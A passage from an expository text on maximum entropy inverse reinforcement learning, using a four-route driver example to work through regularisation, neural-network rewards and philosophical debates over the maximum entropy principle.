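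Their main theorem is that, for rewards that are linear in the features, both the squared error in the weights and the extra log loss on new trips shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trips. Earlier guarantees for IRL gave only 1/√n for the extra loss, so a tenfold improvement would have taken a hundred times as much data, rather than ten times as much. The new rate also matches the standard error above, since the square of 0.41 is about 1/(0.375n) with n = 16.

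In classical theory, the extra loss is about d/(2n) for a correct model with d features and deterministic outcomes. For our driver this is 1/32, or 0.031 nats per trip, on top of the unavoidable 1.125. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no estimator can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights in this setting, even when given the approximate true weights in advance.

The theorem holds only if no feature is redundant, and it measures errors in the weights by their effect on behaviour. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, such as distance and driving time in a city with uniform speeds, their separate weights can be badly wrong even when the predictions are good.

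### Matching the averages only approximately

It is odd to require an exact match with an average that we know is inexact. If our driver follows the maximum entropy distribution, only about one in six logs of 16 trips will average exactly 0.5 turns. For the other logs, the constraint rules out the driver's true distribution. Dudík and colleagues make the general point that empirical averages almost never equal the true ones, so exact constraints almost always exclude the distribution we are trying to find.

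The damage grows with the number of features. Dudík and colleagues map where animal species live, often from a hundred sightings or fewer. Some of their features record whether a variable such as temperature exceeds a given threshold. If the model has to match the averages for every possible threshold, it can place the species only at temperatures where somebody has already seen it.

Approximate matching, which kept the weight finite for a driver who never turns, helps here too. Each expected count must then be within some distance βⱼ of the observed average. The duality argument needs only a small change. If q lies within these limits, its expected return under θ differs from θ·f̄ by at most Σ βⱼ|θⱼ|, so

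H(q) ≤ log Z(θ) − θ·f̄ + Σ βⱼ|θⱼ|.

The highest entropy within the limits equals the lowest value of the right-hand side. So allowing errors in the averages is equivalent to minimising the log loss plus an l1 penalty, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights. Ziebart and colleagues took this result from Dudík and Schapire's *Maximum Entropy Distribution Estimation with Generalized Regularization*.

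If we tolerate an error of 0.15 turns, about one standard error, in our driver's average, the average may lie anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65. Entropy is highest at 0.65, so the weight shrinks from −1.099 to −0.731. If we tolerate an error of 0.5 or more, the uniform distribution falls within the limits and the weight becomes exactly zero. With many features, the penalty removes those with too little evidence in the data.

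Dudík and Schapire show that other penalties on the weights correspond to other ways of treating a mismatch between the model and the demonstrated averages. If the model may miss the averages by any amount but is penalized by the square of the miss, the penalty on the weights is also squared. The l1 and squared penalties can also be read as Bayesian prior beliefs that the weights are probably small, with the l1 penalty corresponding to a Laplace prior and the squared penalty to a Gaussian one.

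The tolerance need not be a guess. For k features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Dudík and Schapire's analysis suggests

β = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)),

which keeps all the true averages within the limits with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 trips, 22 features and a 5% chance of failure, β is 0.058. Doubling the number of features raises it only to 0.061. If the limits hold, the log loss on new data is at most 2β Σ|θⱼ| worse than that of any exponential model one cares to compare, where θ is that model's weight vector. This bound falls more slowly with n than the 1/n rate of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, but it hardly depends on the number of features, so it is the more useful one when features are plentiful and trips are not.

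### Is an average of past trips a constraint at all?

Approximate matching answers part of an older philosophical objection to inferring expectations from observed averages. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes treated "the average is such and such" as information about a distribution. But we only have a log of eight turns in 16 trips, and we must infer from it that the driver's expected number of turns per trip is 0.5. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) calls this step from data to expectations a constraint rule. The usual rule sets expectations equal to observed averages. Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for it unsatisfactory and notes that some of the alternative rules lead to very different probabilities.

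Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, accepts that averages are data and expectations are not, but thinks the method still works if we use entropy only to choose the form of the distribution. We maximise entropy subject to the constraint that the expected number of turns has some value, which we don't need to know. This gives the exponential family with θ unknown, and we then estimate θ from the trips using ordinary statistics.

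With a lot of data, this reduces to the usual rule, because the most likely θ makes the expectation equal to the average. The prior matters more when there is little data. If we give the weight on turns a Gaussian prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, then 16 trips averaging 0.5 turns give a weight of about −0.95 and an expectation of 0.56 turns per trip. After 1,600 trips with the same average, the expectation would differ from 0.5 by less than 0.001.

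The reply answers well the complaint that an average is not an expectation, but it does less to justify the choice of what to average. Caticha observes that anyone who knows the data also knows the average of their squares, their cubes and every other function of them. In the log with eight trips on A and eight on B, the average number of turns is 0.5, and so is the average of the squared number of turns. If we match only the first average, route D gets one trip in 16. If we match only the second, it gets about one in 68, and if we match both, it gets none. Maximum likelihood would fit any of these models without signalling a problem. Caticha concludes that the method applies only if we already know that the chosen quantity is relevant to the question, and that it gives no answer if all we have is data.

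In IRL, that knowledge has to come from the assumption about the reward. If the return is linear in the number of turns, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee gives a reason to match the average that is independent of entropy. This is a better defence of the constraint rule than most applications of maximum entropy have, but it depends on having the right features. If a driver minds the second turn much more than the first, the return is not linear in turns, and neither likelihood nor a penalty on the weights would correct for the missing feature.

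### Rewards computed by neural networks

One way to avoid choosing features by hand is to let a neural network calculate the reward from a raw description of each state, such as an image. The likelihood method carries over with little change. If R(τ) is the return that the network assigns to a trajectory, the average log likelihood is the average of R over the demonstrations minus log Z, and its gradient is

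the demonstrated average of ∇R(τ) − the model's expected ∇R(τ),

where ∇R(τ) shows how the return responds to each parameter of the network. For a linear reward, ∇R(τ) is simply f(τ), and we recover the earlier formula.

Gleave and Toyer prove that likelihood and feature matching lead to the same updates when the reward is linear. They note that a nonlinear reward loses the "maximum-entropy feature-matching justification", although the method still seems to work well in practice. That justification needs a fixed list of features to match, and a neural network reward has none because ∇R(τ) changes during training. The likelihood is also no longer guaranteed to have a single peak.

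Suppose that the network can tell the streets apart and is flexible enough to give each of the four routes its own return. Trained on eight trips along A and eight along B, it can keep raising the likelihood by lowering the returns of C and D, so that its predictions approach half A and half B. This is the distribution that maximum entropy ruled out because it introduced an unsupported preference between B and C. The model still uses the exponential formula, but the formula no longer restrains it, so any restraint has to come from the design of the network, penalties on its parameters or stopping the training early.

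*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward linear and uses a neural network elsewhere. The demonstrations are sequences of fraudulent payments at the payment company Ant International. An action is the choice of card, device, amount and waiting time for the next payment. The features include combinations of an action with the response to the previous payment, such as switching cards but keeping the same device after the platform's risk controls reject a payment.

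There are too many possible payments for exact forward and backward passes. He and colleagues instead train a neural network policy to maximise the current reward plus an entropy bonus, and estimate the expected feature averages from sequences it generates. Each generated sequence starts with the opening payments of a real one, so they compare two continuations of the same history. The reward weights start at zero and are updated using the gap between the real and generated averages, with a squared penalty to discourage large weights. They then retrain the policy on the new reward.

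The generated sequences serve as extra training data for fraud detectors, and in the company's tests they improved detection more than sequences from competing generators. Because the reward is linear, an analyst can see how much each feature contributed to the score of a suspicious payment. But a model of the platform's risk controls supplies the responses to the generated payments, because the researchers cannot observe things like account balances. Errors in that model change the expected averages, which changes the gradient and therefore the weights.

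## Why prefer the distribution with the most entropy?

The most uncertain distribution that fits the evidence is not obviously the best choice. Real drivers have habits, and one who splits trips evenly between A and B is easier to predict than the maximum entropy model allows. Supporters of the principle have argued that the maximum entropy distribution avoids unsupported assumptions, gives the safest forecast, is required by consistency, and agrees with more sequences of trips than any rival does. Critics reply that the principle conflicts with the standard Bayesian way of learning from evidence.

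### Preferences that nobody observed

The split of half A and half B matches the driver's average, but it implies a preference for B over C that the data don't support. Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, sums up the case for the principle before criticising it: "one should not jump to unwarranted conclusions, or add capricious assumptions". Williamson and Landes (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, similarly say that beliefs should agree with our evidence about physical probabilities and otherwise stay sufficiently neutral between the basic possibilities.

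We can turn this into a proof for routes with equal feature counts. Suppose a rule of inference returns one distribution for any given evidence and doesn't depend on the names of the routes. B and C both have one turn, so swapping their names leaves the constraints unchanged, and the rule must return the same distribution. But swapping the names also swaps the probabilities of B and C, so those probabilities must be equal.

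The proof requires the rule to return a single distribution. A rule that returned both "half A, half B" and "half A, half C" would treat B and C alike, but neither distribution would give them equal probabilities.

One objection is that the driver may prefer B, perhaps because of the bakery. Paris (2014), in *What You See Is What You Get*, answers such objections by noting that the critic is using knowledge that was missing from the constraints. If we know about the bakery, we should add it as a feature. B and C then have different feature counts and are no longer symmetric. Paris concedes that writing down everything we know is a serious difficulty in everyday use. The argument also takes the list of routes as given, and a different list can lead to different probabilities.

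Even with the right features, symmetry justifies less than the exponential model assumes. Suppose we also count traffic lights, and the fitted weight of a light is half that of a turn. A route with one turn and no lights then has the same return as a route with two lights and no turns, so the model gives them equal probabilities. This equality comes only from the exponential form. Symmetry does not require it, because swapping the two routes would change the average numbers of turns and lights.

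Symmetry also doesn't single out entropy as the quantity to maximise. Another way to spread trips out is to choose the matching distribution that minimises Σ p(τ)², the probability that two independent trips use the same route. For our driver, this rule gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. It treats B and C alike, and two trips use the same route 37.5% of the time, compared with 39.1% under maximum entropy.

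The zero for route D itself looks like an unsupported conclusion, since the evidence allows the driver to use D on up to a quarter of trips. We could require a rule to give some probability to everything the evidence permits, but many rules would still qualify. For example, choosing the distribution with the largest Σ √p(τ) gives about 0.58, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.08. Any share for D strictly between zero and one quarter is possible if B and C share the one-turn trips equally. Paris acknowledges that many other methods of inference also respect symmetry.

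### The safest forecast

A different argument starts from prediction. Suppose we must assign a probability to each route, and our forecast is scored by the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability we gave the route the driver takes. We know nothing about the driver's habits except the average number of turns, 0.5. A cautious forecaster might look for the forecast with the lowest worst-case expected loss.

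Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, describe this as a game. A decision maker chooses the forecast, while an opponent called Nature chooses the true distribution from those that satisfy the constraints. They prove that the maximum entropy distribution is the decision maker's best choice. They trace this result back at least to the mathematician Flemming Topsøe in 1979.

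The proof has two steps. Let p be the maximum entropy distribution. The expected log loss of p is H(p) under every distribution with the demonstrated averages, by the same equation that showed p to be the unique maximum.

In the four-route example, the loss on any trip is 0.575 nats plus 1.099 for each turn, so the expected loss depends only on the average number of turns. If the driver averages 0.5 turns per trip, it is 1.125 nats, however they divide their trips among the routes.

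Next, take any other forecast r. One of Nature's options is to make p the true distribution, in which case the expected loss of r is

−Σ p(τ) log r(τ) = H(p) + Σ p(τ) log(p(τ)/r(τ)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to r, which is positive whenever r differs from p. So every other forecast has a worst case above 1.125.

The table compares several forecasts, with probabilities in the order A, B, C, D. Losses are in nats, and the worst case is over all distributions that average 0.5 turns.

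| Forecast | Driver uses half A, half B | Driver uses three quarters A, one quarter D | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy: 0.5625, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.0625 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Smallest Σp²: 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 1.040 | infinite | infinite |
| Largest Σ√p: 0.58, 0.17, 0.17, 0.08 | 1.158 | 1.040 | 1.158 |
| All routes equal: 0.25 each | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

The forecast with the smallest Σp² does better than maximum entropy if the driver never uses D, but a single trip on D gives it an infinite loss. The equal forecast also has the same average loss against every driver, but that loss is higher than maximum entropy's. The best forecast averages 0.5 turns, although the rules of the game don't require it to.

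The proof doesn't depend on the number of routes, so the guarantee also holds for paths across a city. A version based on causal entropy extends it to random outcomes. The guarantee does depend on the driver's average number of turns. If that average is 0.7 next month, the expected loss rises to 0.575 + 1.099 × 0.7, or 1.344 nats.

Log loss is clearly the right penalty for some tasks. Grünwald and Dawid mention coding and a form of betting called Kelly gambling. A code designed for a forecast p uses about −log₂ p(τ) bits to record a trip τ, so a long record of our driver's routes would take about 1.62 bits per trip under any habits that fit the average. A Kelly gambler divides the whole stake among the routes in proportion to their forecast probabilities. A gambler who put nothing on D would lose everything the first time the driver took it, which corresponds to an infinite log loss.

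A road planner may have no reason to treat a surprise on D as a catastrophe. Grünwald and Dawid show that other penalties lead to other versions of entropy. Under squared error, the safest forecast for our driver is the one with the smallest Σp². Its expected penalty is 0.625 for every matching driver, while that of the maximum Shannon entropy forecast can reach 0.641. The argument therefore supports Shannon entropy only for a forecaster who has reason to care about log loss.

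Treating a commuter as an opponent is also odd. If we were confident that the driver used A and one of the one-turn routes, but did not know which, a forecast of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0 would have an expected loss of 1.040, lower than the guaranteed 1.125. A worst-case rule makes no use of such beliefs. Grünwald and Dawid stay neutral about whether anyone should adopt the worst-case approach, and warn that all such approaches have problems.

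A forecaster who accepts log loss and an adversary must still decide what the adversary is trying to maximise. We have assumed it is total loss, but some of this loss is unavoidable because the driver is unpredictable. We could instead measure regret, the extra loss compared with a forecaster who knows the driver's true probabilities. The maximum entropy forecast has a regret of 0.432 if the driver splits trips between A and B, and 0.562 if the driver uses A three quarters of the time and D otherwise. The forecast with the largest Σ√p has regrets of 0.465 and 0.478 in the same two cases. Its worst regret is lower, so maximum entropy is not the safest choice by this measure. Grünwald and Dawid consider this kind of comparison more natural in many statistical problems.

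### Consistency requirements

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to justify the principle without choosing a penalty or an opponent. They listed requirements that any sensible method of inference should meet and argued that only maximum entropy meets them all. For our driver, the requirements are as follows.

Uniqueness means that the same evidence always leads to one answer. Invariance means that renaming the routes changes only the names in the answer. Subset independence means that learning how the driver chooses between B and C should not change the ratio of A's probability to D's, because the two pairs are separate groups of routes. System independence means that analysing two unrelated problems together, such as the routes of two drivers who have never met, should give the same answers as analysing each alone.

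Johnson and Shore (1983) acknowledged in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"* that their original proof had a gap, because the axioms did not imply the result for a finite list of options like our routes. They fixed this by adding an axiom that requires a learner to keep its earlier estimate if the new information is consistent with it. Later authors often add maximality instead, which requires every option to have the same probability when there is no information.

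Shore and Johnson assumed that the method works by maximising some quantity, and then showed which quantity it must be. Jeffrey Paris and Alena Vencovská dropped this assumption in 1990. They considered any procedure that turns a set of linear constraints into one probability distribution, and found that only maximum entropy satisfies their common-sense principles. *Common sense and maximum entropy* (Paris, 1998) argues that a single principle is enough within this setting. The 1990 result supports maximum entropy only if we accept its principles. Minimising Σp² also gives one distribution for each set of linear constraints, so it must violate at least one of the principles, and a critic can ask whether common sense requires that one.

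The main dispute is about system independence. Suppose we want to forecast the driver's routes on Monday and Tuesday, and we know only that the average is 0.5 turns on each day. We could find a separate distribution for each day, or one distribution over the 16 possible pairs of routes. Maximising Shannon entropy gives the same result both ways. Each day has the same probabilities as before, and the two days are independent, so the driver takes D on both days with probability 1/16 × 1/16.

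Minimising Σp², by contrast, gives inconsistent results. It gives D no probability when applied to each day separately, but a probability of 1/26 on each day when applied to the 16 pairs. The result for pairs also implies that a driver who takes D on Monday is certain to take A on Tuesday, although nothing in the evidence connects the days.

This does not settle the matter, because system independence has more than one reading. Suppose we already know that the days are independent, and so consider only joint distributions in which the two days' probabilities multiply. The sum of squares over the pairs is then Monday's sum multiplied by Tuesday's. Minimising the product means minimising each sum separately, so the two methods agree and D gets zero either way.

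Uffink argued in 1995 that the proofs of uniqueness either fail or need unreasonably strong assumptions. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, restate his theorem that a whole family of rules satisfies the axioms. Each rule chooses the distribution with the largest value of

(Σ p(τ)^q)^(1/(1−q))

for some positive number q. Setting q = 2 gives the smallest Σp², q = ½ gives the largest Σ√p, and Shannon entropy is the limit as q approaches 1. According to Jizba and Korbel, Shore and Johnson's proof assumed more than their axiom stated. It assumed that if the constraints on two systems say nothing about an interaction, the systems must come out independent. Jizba and Korbel call this strong system independence and agree that adding it makes Shannon entropy the only choice. But they do not think we can take it for granted, because having no information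 about a connection is different from knowing that there is none.

*Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data* (Pressé and colleagues, 2013) defends the original result. It argues that a consistent method should multiply the probabilities of two events when no data couple them, and that other entropies introduce biases the data do not support. The inference from D on Monday to A on Tuesday is such a bias. The physicist Constantino Tsallis, who proposed one of the alternative entropies, objected that the axioms do not apply to many complex systems with strong correlations. *Reply to C. Tsallis' "Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms"* (Pressé and colleagues, 2015) rejects his objection.

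Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, agree with the critics about some applications in ecology and economics. They show that strong system independence makes the effective number of configurations grow exponentially with the size of the system. For our driver, this number is the exponential of the entropy, or about 3.1 effective routes per day. Over five independent working days, this becomes about 277 effective sequences. A commuter who picks a route on Monday and keeps to it all week has only 3.1 effective sequences, so assuming independence between days would be badly wrong for that commuter.

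But changing the entropy is a poor way to model a driver who tends to repeat the same route. Minimising Σp² would correlate Monday's route with Tuesday's, but it would pair D with A instead of pairing each route with itself. If we suspect that the driver repeats routes, we can add a feature that counts changes of route from one day to the next and match its observed average. Maximising Shannon entropy then gives a distribution with the right amount of repetition. Choosing a different q assumes a particular pattern of correlation before anyone has checked for it.

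Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, try to recover uniqueness without assuming strong system independence. They accept the weaker reading, in which we consider only independent distributions because we know the systems are independent. For identical systems, they find that this narrows the choice to a family with one free number, which corresponds to q. They then require a single entropy that works for every kind of system and treats all independent systems consistently, and conclude that only the logarithmic form remains.

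Their reply depends on wanting one entropy for all problems. Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, finds this attractive because it is unclear how to handle a system made of several parts if different systems need different entropies. He also defends independence on practical grounds. Science would be impossible if we could not study part of the world while ignoring the rest, so a useful method should treat things as independent until evidence connects them. Caticha presents these as design criteria that people choose, not requirements imposed by the laws of nature.

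For trajectories, this practical defence is more convincing than the claim that no other choice is logically permissible. A researcher who models taxi routes has to leave out the weather in other cities and what the driver had for breakfast. Assuming that unmeasured connections don't exist keeps the model manageable and easy to correct. But the driver's trips may still be connected, and the axioms are no evidence that they aren't.

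### Counting sequences of trips

Entropy also has a simple link to counting, which Ludwig Boltzmann used in the 1870s to study gases. Suppose we know that the driver made 16 trips with eight turns in all, but have lost the record of which routes they were. One possibility is nine trips on A, three on B, three on C and one on D. These numbers are the maximum entropy probabilities multiplied by 16. The number of different orders in which the trips could have happened is

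16! / (9! 3! 3! 1!) = 1,601,600.

Eight trips on A and eight on B can be ordered in only 16!/(8! 8!) = 12,870 ways, and twelve on A and four on D in only 1,820. The split 9, 3, 3, 1 has more orders than any other split with eight turns. It accounts for about 15% of all the sequences that fit, and similar splits such as 9, 4, 2, 1 account for much of the rest.

The differences grow rapidly with the number of trips, because the logarithm of the number of orders is approximately the number of trips times the entropy. With 160 trips and 80 turns, the split 90, 30, 30, 10 has more than 10²⁸ times as many orders as an even split between A and B. In a very long log, almost every sequence with the right average has proportions close to those of the maximum entropy distribution.

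To get probabilities from these counts, we have to assume that all the sequences were equally likely beforehand. The 16 trips involved two decisions each about whether to turn, and eight of those 32 decisions were turns. The chance that both decisions on a given trip were turns (D) is therefore 8/32 × 7/31, or 0.056, and the chance that neither was (A) is 24/32 × 23/31, or 0.556. The maximum entropy probabilities are 0.0625 for D and 0.5625 for A, and the differences shrink towards zero as the number of trips grows.

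The assumption that every sequence of routes is equally likely is strange for a learner who wants to know what the driver likes. It implies that the driver chooses among the four routes at random and does not mind turning. Such a driver averages one turn per trip, and would make exactly eight turns in only about one of every 400 logs of 16 trips. Under this assumption, the low average is therefore a coincidence. Past trips also would not help predict future ones, and each route would still have a probability of one quarter.

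The count works under a weaker assumption, that sequences with the same total number of turns are equally likely, which allows for drivers who dislike turning. A driver who follows the exponential model with weight θ satisfies this assumption, because the probability of a log of 16 trips is exp(θ × total turns) / Z(θ)¹⁶, which depends only on the total. But this argument is circular, because it assumes the exponential model it is meant to justify.

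The answer changes if we start by considering every split of the trips equally likely, rather than every sequence. There are 25 ways to divide 16 trips among the four routes so that they total eight turns, and 8, 8, 0, 0 is now as likely as 9, 3, 3, 1. In a very long log with the same average, the expected shares of A, B, C and D become 7/12, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/12. These shares treat B and C alike and give every route some probability, but D's share is a third higher than under maximum entropy. Someone who thinks that drivers differ in their habits might well find this starting point more natural, since it leaves room to learn from past trips.

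### The conflict with Bayesian conditioning

Counting sequences after learning their total is an example of Bayesian conditioning. A Bayesian learner gives every possibility a probability in advance, discards those that the evidence rules out, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony showed that maximum entropy can conflict with this procedure.

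If we know nothing about the driver, the maximum entropy distribution gives each of the four routes a probability of ¼. Once we know the average number of turns, the two turns are independent under the maximum entropy distribution, and each has probability s, which is half that average. Route A then has probability (1 − s)² and route D has probability s².

If learning the average is ordinary conditioning, the learner must already have probabilities for the different values of s. To match the starting point, (1 − s)² and s² must each average ¼ over those probabilities. Subtracting one from the other shows that 1 − 2s averages zero, so s averages ½. The average of s² then equals the square of the average of s, which is possible only if s cannot vary. The learner must therefore have been certain from the start that the driver averages one turn per trip, and must have given an average of 0.5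 zero probability.

Teddy Seidenfeld extended the case against maximum entropy in 1986. Grünwald and Dawid cite his work, among others, on the conflict between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating, and acknowledge that their own generalisation has the same problem. One of their referees remarked that they had merely "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality".

One reply is that a learner conditions on events, which either happen or do not, like a trip on route D, whereas a statement about the expected number of turns restricts which probabilities we may assign. Caticha and Giffin show that when the new information is observed data, maximising entropy relative to the earlier distribution gives exactly Bayes' rule. On this view, conditioning is a special case of maximum entropy, and Friedman and Shimony are wrong to assign prior probabilities to constraints.

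The reply is harder to defend in inverse reinforcement learning, where the averages come from logs. Observing eight turns in 16 trips is an event, so a Bayesian can condition on it. Uffink considers the step from observed averages to constraints crucial to whether the two methods conflict.

Paris's defence of maximum entropy has a similar limitation. Suppose all we know about a coin is that heads is at least as likely as tails. Maximum entropy gives heads a probability of ½, the lowest value allowed, while some critics think ¾ would be more reasonable. Paris replies that the probabilities are degrees of belief, not estimates of the coin's true tendency. Someone with no information already gives heads ½, which fits the constraint, so learning the constraint gives them no reason to change.

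But a route model is usually supposed to estimate the driver's true tendencies. If we learn only that a driver averages at most one turn per trip, maximum entropy predicts an average of exactly one, because the equal distribution averages one turn and so satisfies the limit. A planner trying to estimate the average would probably choose a lower number. The same happened when we allowed an error of 0.15 in the observed average, and the model's average moved to 0.65, the end of the range nearest to the equal distribution. This shift can be a sensible precaution against too little data if we treat it as a penalty on large weights, but it doesn't give a neutral estimate.

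### Judy Benjamin and the missing information

Van Fraassen's best-known objection uses the heroine of the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is lost during war games in an area divided equally between her own Blue Army and the Red Army. Each army's territory is split equally into a headquarters area and a second area, so she starts by giving each of the four areas a probability of ¼. Her duty officer then tells her by radio that if she is in Red territory, the probability is ¾ that she is in its headquarters area.

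Maximum entropy, applied relative to her earlier probabilities, raises the probability of Blue from 0.50 to about 0.53, even though the message seems to contain nothing about whether she is in Red or Blue territory. If the officer had said ⅞ instead of ¾, it would have risen to 0.58. Van Fraassen compares the result to wishful thinking.

The same thing can happen with routes. Suppose we start with four equally likely routes, of which only B and C have exactly one turn, and learn that when the driver makes exactly one turn, the route is B three times out of four. Maximum entropy lowers the probability of a one-turn trip from 0.50 to about 0.47. The uneven split between B and C leaves less uncertainty within that pair than the even split between A and D leaves within theirs, so moving some probability to A and D raises the total entropy. The ratio of A to D stays the same, so subset independence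 still holds.

Peter Williams, who had defended the principle in 1980, pointed out to van Fraassen that the effect is less strange than it looks. As the officer's figure approaches one, Judy becomes certain that she is not in the second Red area. Ordinary conditioning on this removes one of the four equal areas and leaves Blue with a probability of ⅔, which is the limit of the maximum entropy answer. If Blue stayed at ½ for every figure below one, it would have to jump to ⅔ when the figure reached one. Van Fraassen added the point in a footnote and thought it might be the start of a better justification for the rule.

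Continuity does not prove that the intermediate answers are right. Another rule, favoured by Douven and Romeijn, minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction, from the earlier distribution to the new one. It keeps the probability of Blue at ½ for every figure below one, so the probability jumps when the figure reaches one. Whether the jump is a fault depends on what the officer's message means. A report that Judy is certainly not in one of the areas may be a different kind of information from a report about how likely she is to be there.

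*Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (Vasudevan, 2020) makes the maximum entropy answer easier to understand by interpreting it as charity towards the officer. On this reading, Judy assumes that the message leaves out no relevant information, rather than trying to be as uncertain as possible. *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (McCutcheon, 2019), a reply that appeared before Vasudevan's article reached its journal issue, accepts that the rule makes hidden assumptions but gives a different account of them.

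If Vasudevan is right, a modeller who applies the rule to a driver is charitably assuming that their own feature list leaves out nothing relevant. The modeller, not the driver, chose to summarise the trips by an average of 0.5 turns and to ignore bakeries. The assumption may be reasonable if the modeller has tested several lists against new trips, but it has little support if they used whatever the map database recorded.

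Caticha's earlier suggestion was to use maximum entropy only for the exponential form and to estimate the weight by ordinary statistics. This avoids the conflict if the learner updates a prior on the weight by Bayes' rule, but it violates the maximality axiom. Suppose the learner considers averages of 0.5 and 1.5 turns equally likely before seeing any trips. Its initial probabilities for A, B, C and D are then 5/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 5/16, rather than ¼ each. Routes A and D start with higher probabilities because a driver who dislikes turns favours A, a driver who likes them favours D, and the learner does not yet know which kind of driver it is watching.

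## Does the answer depend on how options and features are described?

The argument that B and C deserve equal probabilities depends on a fixed list of routes, which somebody has to draw up. Suppose route B follows a street with a strip of grass down the middle, and a new edition of the map shows the two sides as separate roads. The driver's options are now A, two variants of B with one turn each, C and D.

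The trips still average 0.5 turns, but the partition function is now 1 + 3x + x². Matching the average requires 3x² + 3x − 1 = 0, which gives x = 0.264 and a weight of −1.333 on turns, instead of −1.099. C's probability falls from 0.188 to 0.142, while B's variants together get 0.283. The inferred dislike of turning is about 20% stronger, even though the driver and the trips are the same. This is because the list now has three options with one turn and still only one with none, so a stronger dislike of turns is needed to keep the average at 0.5.

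### Dividing up the possibilities

Finer divisions have larger effects. Each row of the table matches an average of 0.5 turns.

| List of options | Weight on turns | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four routes | −1.099 | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| B in two variants | −1.333 | 0.537 | 0.283 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| B in ten variants | −2.422 | 0.504 | 0.447 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| A in five variants | 0 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

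As the number of variants of B grows, the distribution approaches half A and half B. On the original list, the principle of maximum entropy rules out this distribution because it favours B over C without evidence.

Dividing A into variants weakens the inferred dislike of turning instead. With five variants of A, a driver who picks at random among the eight options averages 0.5 turns, so the weight is zero and our driver seems not to mind turning. With six variants, the weight is positive and our driver seems to enjoy turning.

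If we have no evidence, maximum entropy gives every option on the list the same probability. This is the principle of indifference, and the old objection to it is that the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, give the example of an object we know nothing about. If we distinguish only between colourful and not colourful, the probability that it is colourful is 1/2. If we instead distinguish by whether each of red, blue and green is present, seven of the eight combinations include at least one colour, so the probability that it is colourful is 7/8.

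Halpern and Koller prove that a rule that gives the same answer under every description would be very weak. It would not let us assume by default that two unrelated propositions are independent, and from non-probabilistic facts we could infer almost nothing beyond what follows logically. For our driver, logic alone gives only the limits on A's and D's shares that we had before maximising entropy.

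Halpern and Koller conclude that the choice of language carries information, and that a method that goes beyond the evidence must depend on that choice to some degree. They are not entirely comfortable with this, because two agents with different sensors that have not yet observed anything should hardly disagree about the distance to a tree. Two researchers who study the same taxi log with different maps are in a similar position.

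Some changes of description are harmless. If we divide every route into the same number of variants, for instance by recording whether it rained on each trip, the weight and the route probabilities stay the same. *Measure Selection* (2013) distinguishes language independence, which maximum entropy has, from representation independence, which it lacks. New editions of maps do not divide all routes equally, so they can change the results.

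### Irrelevant alternatives

The trouble comes from a property of the exponential form that we met when roadworks closed route C, namely that the ratio of two routes' probabilities does not depend on what else is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows that it leads to the exponential form without any appeal to entropy. Suppose the ratio of two options' probabilities is some function ψ of the difference between their returns. With three options, the ratio of A to C must equal the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C, so

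ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂).

If better options are always more probable, only an exponential function satisfies this. Pitis also derives the entropy bonus by further assuming a link between an option's probability and the value lost by removing it, and acknowledges that this assumption is strong.

Gerard Debreu pointed out the weakness of the property in 1960, and economists usually explain it with buses. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. The exponential model gives each option a probability of one third, so the probability of driving drops from a half to a third, although the blue bus gives drivers no new reason to switch. Pitis offers a modern version in which a language model chooses among 11 equally good responses, ten of them paraphrases of one another, and the paraphrases together get 91% of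 the probability.

Our driver's predicted routes also change if we keep the weight at −1.099 and add a second variant of B. The probability of A falls from 0.563 to 0.474, and the predicted average number of turns rises from 0.5 to 0.579. So the list of options affects predictions from known weights as well as weights inferred from known behaviour.

Pitis recommends the nested logit as one remedy. The modeller groups similar options into nests and treats each choice as picking first a nest and then an option inside it. If the two variants of B form a nest, they count as 2^(1/s) options, where s measures how similar they are. At s = 1 they count as two, as before, and as s grows the count approaches one. The modeller still has to decide which options belong together, and learning s from data requires observations of how people switch between them.

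### Routes that overlap

The multinomial logit, the standard model in transport research, has the same exponential formula as maximum entropy IRL but a different justification. It assumes that travellers pick the route with the highest return, and that each route's return includes an independent random term for everything the analyst cannot see. But on a real road network, most routes share roads with many others. Two routes that share nine tenths of their length also share most of their unseen qualities, such as a pleasant view or a badly timed traffic light, so their random terms are not independent. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) notes that the resulting path probabilities are unrealistic.

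A common correction gives each route a path size, which is smaller the more it overlaps with others. *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) uses the formula

PS(i) = Σ (Lₐ / Lᵢ) × (1 / Nₐ),

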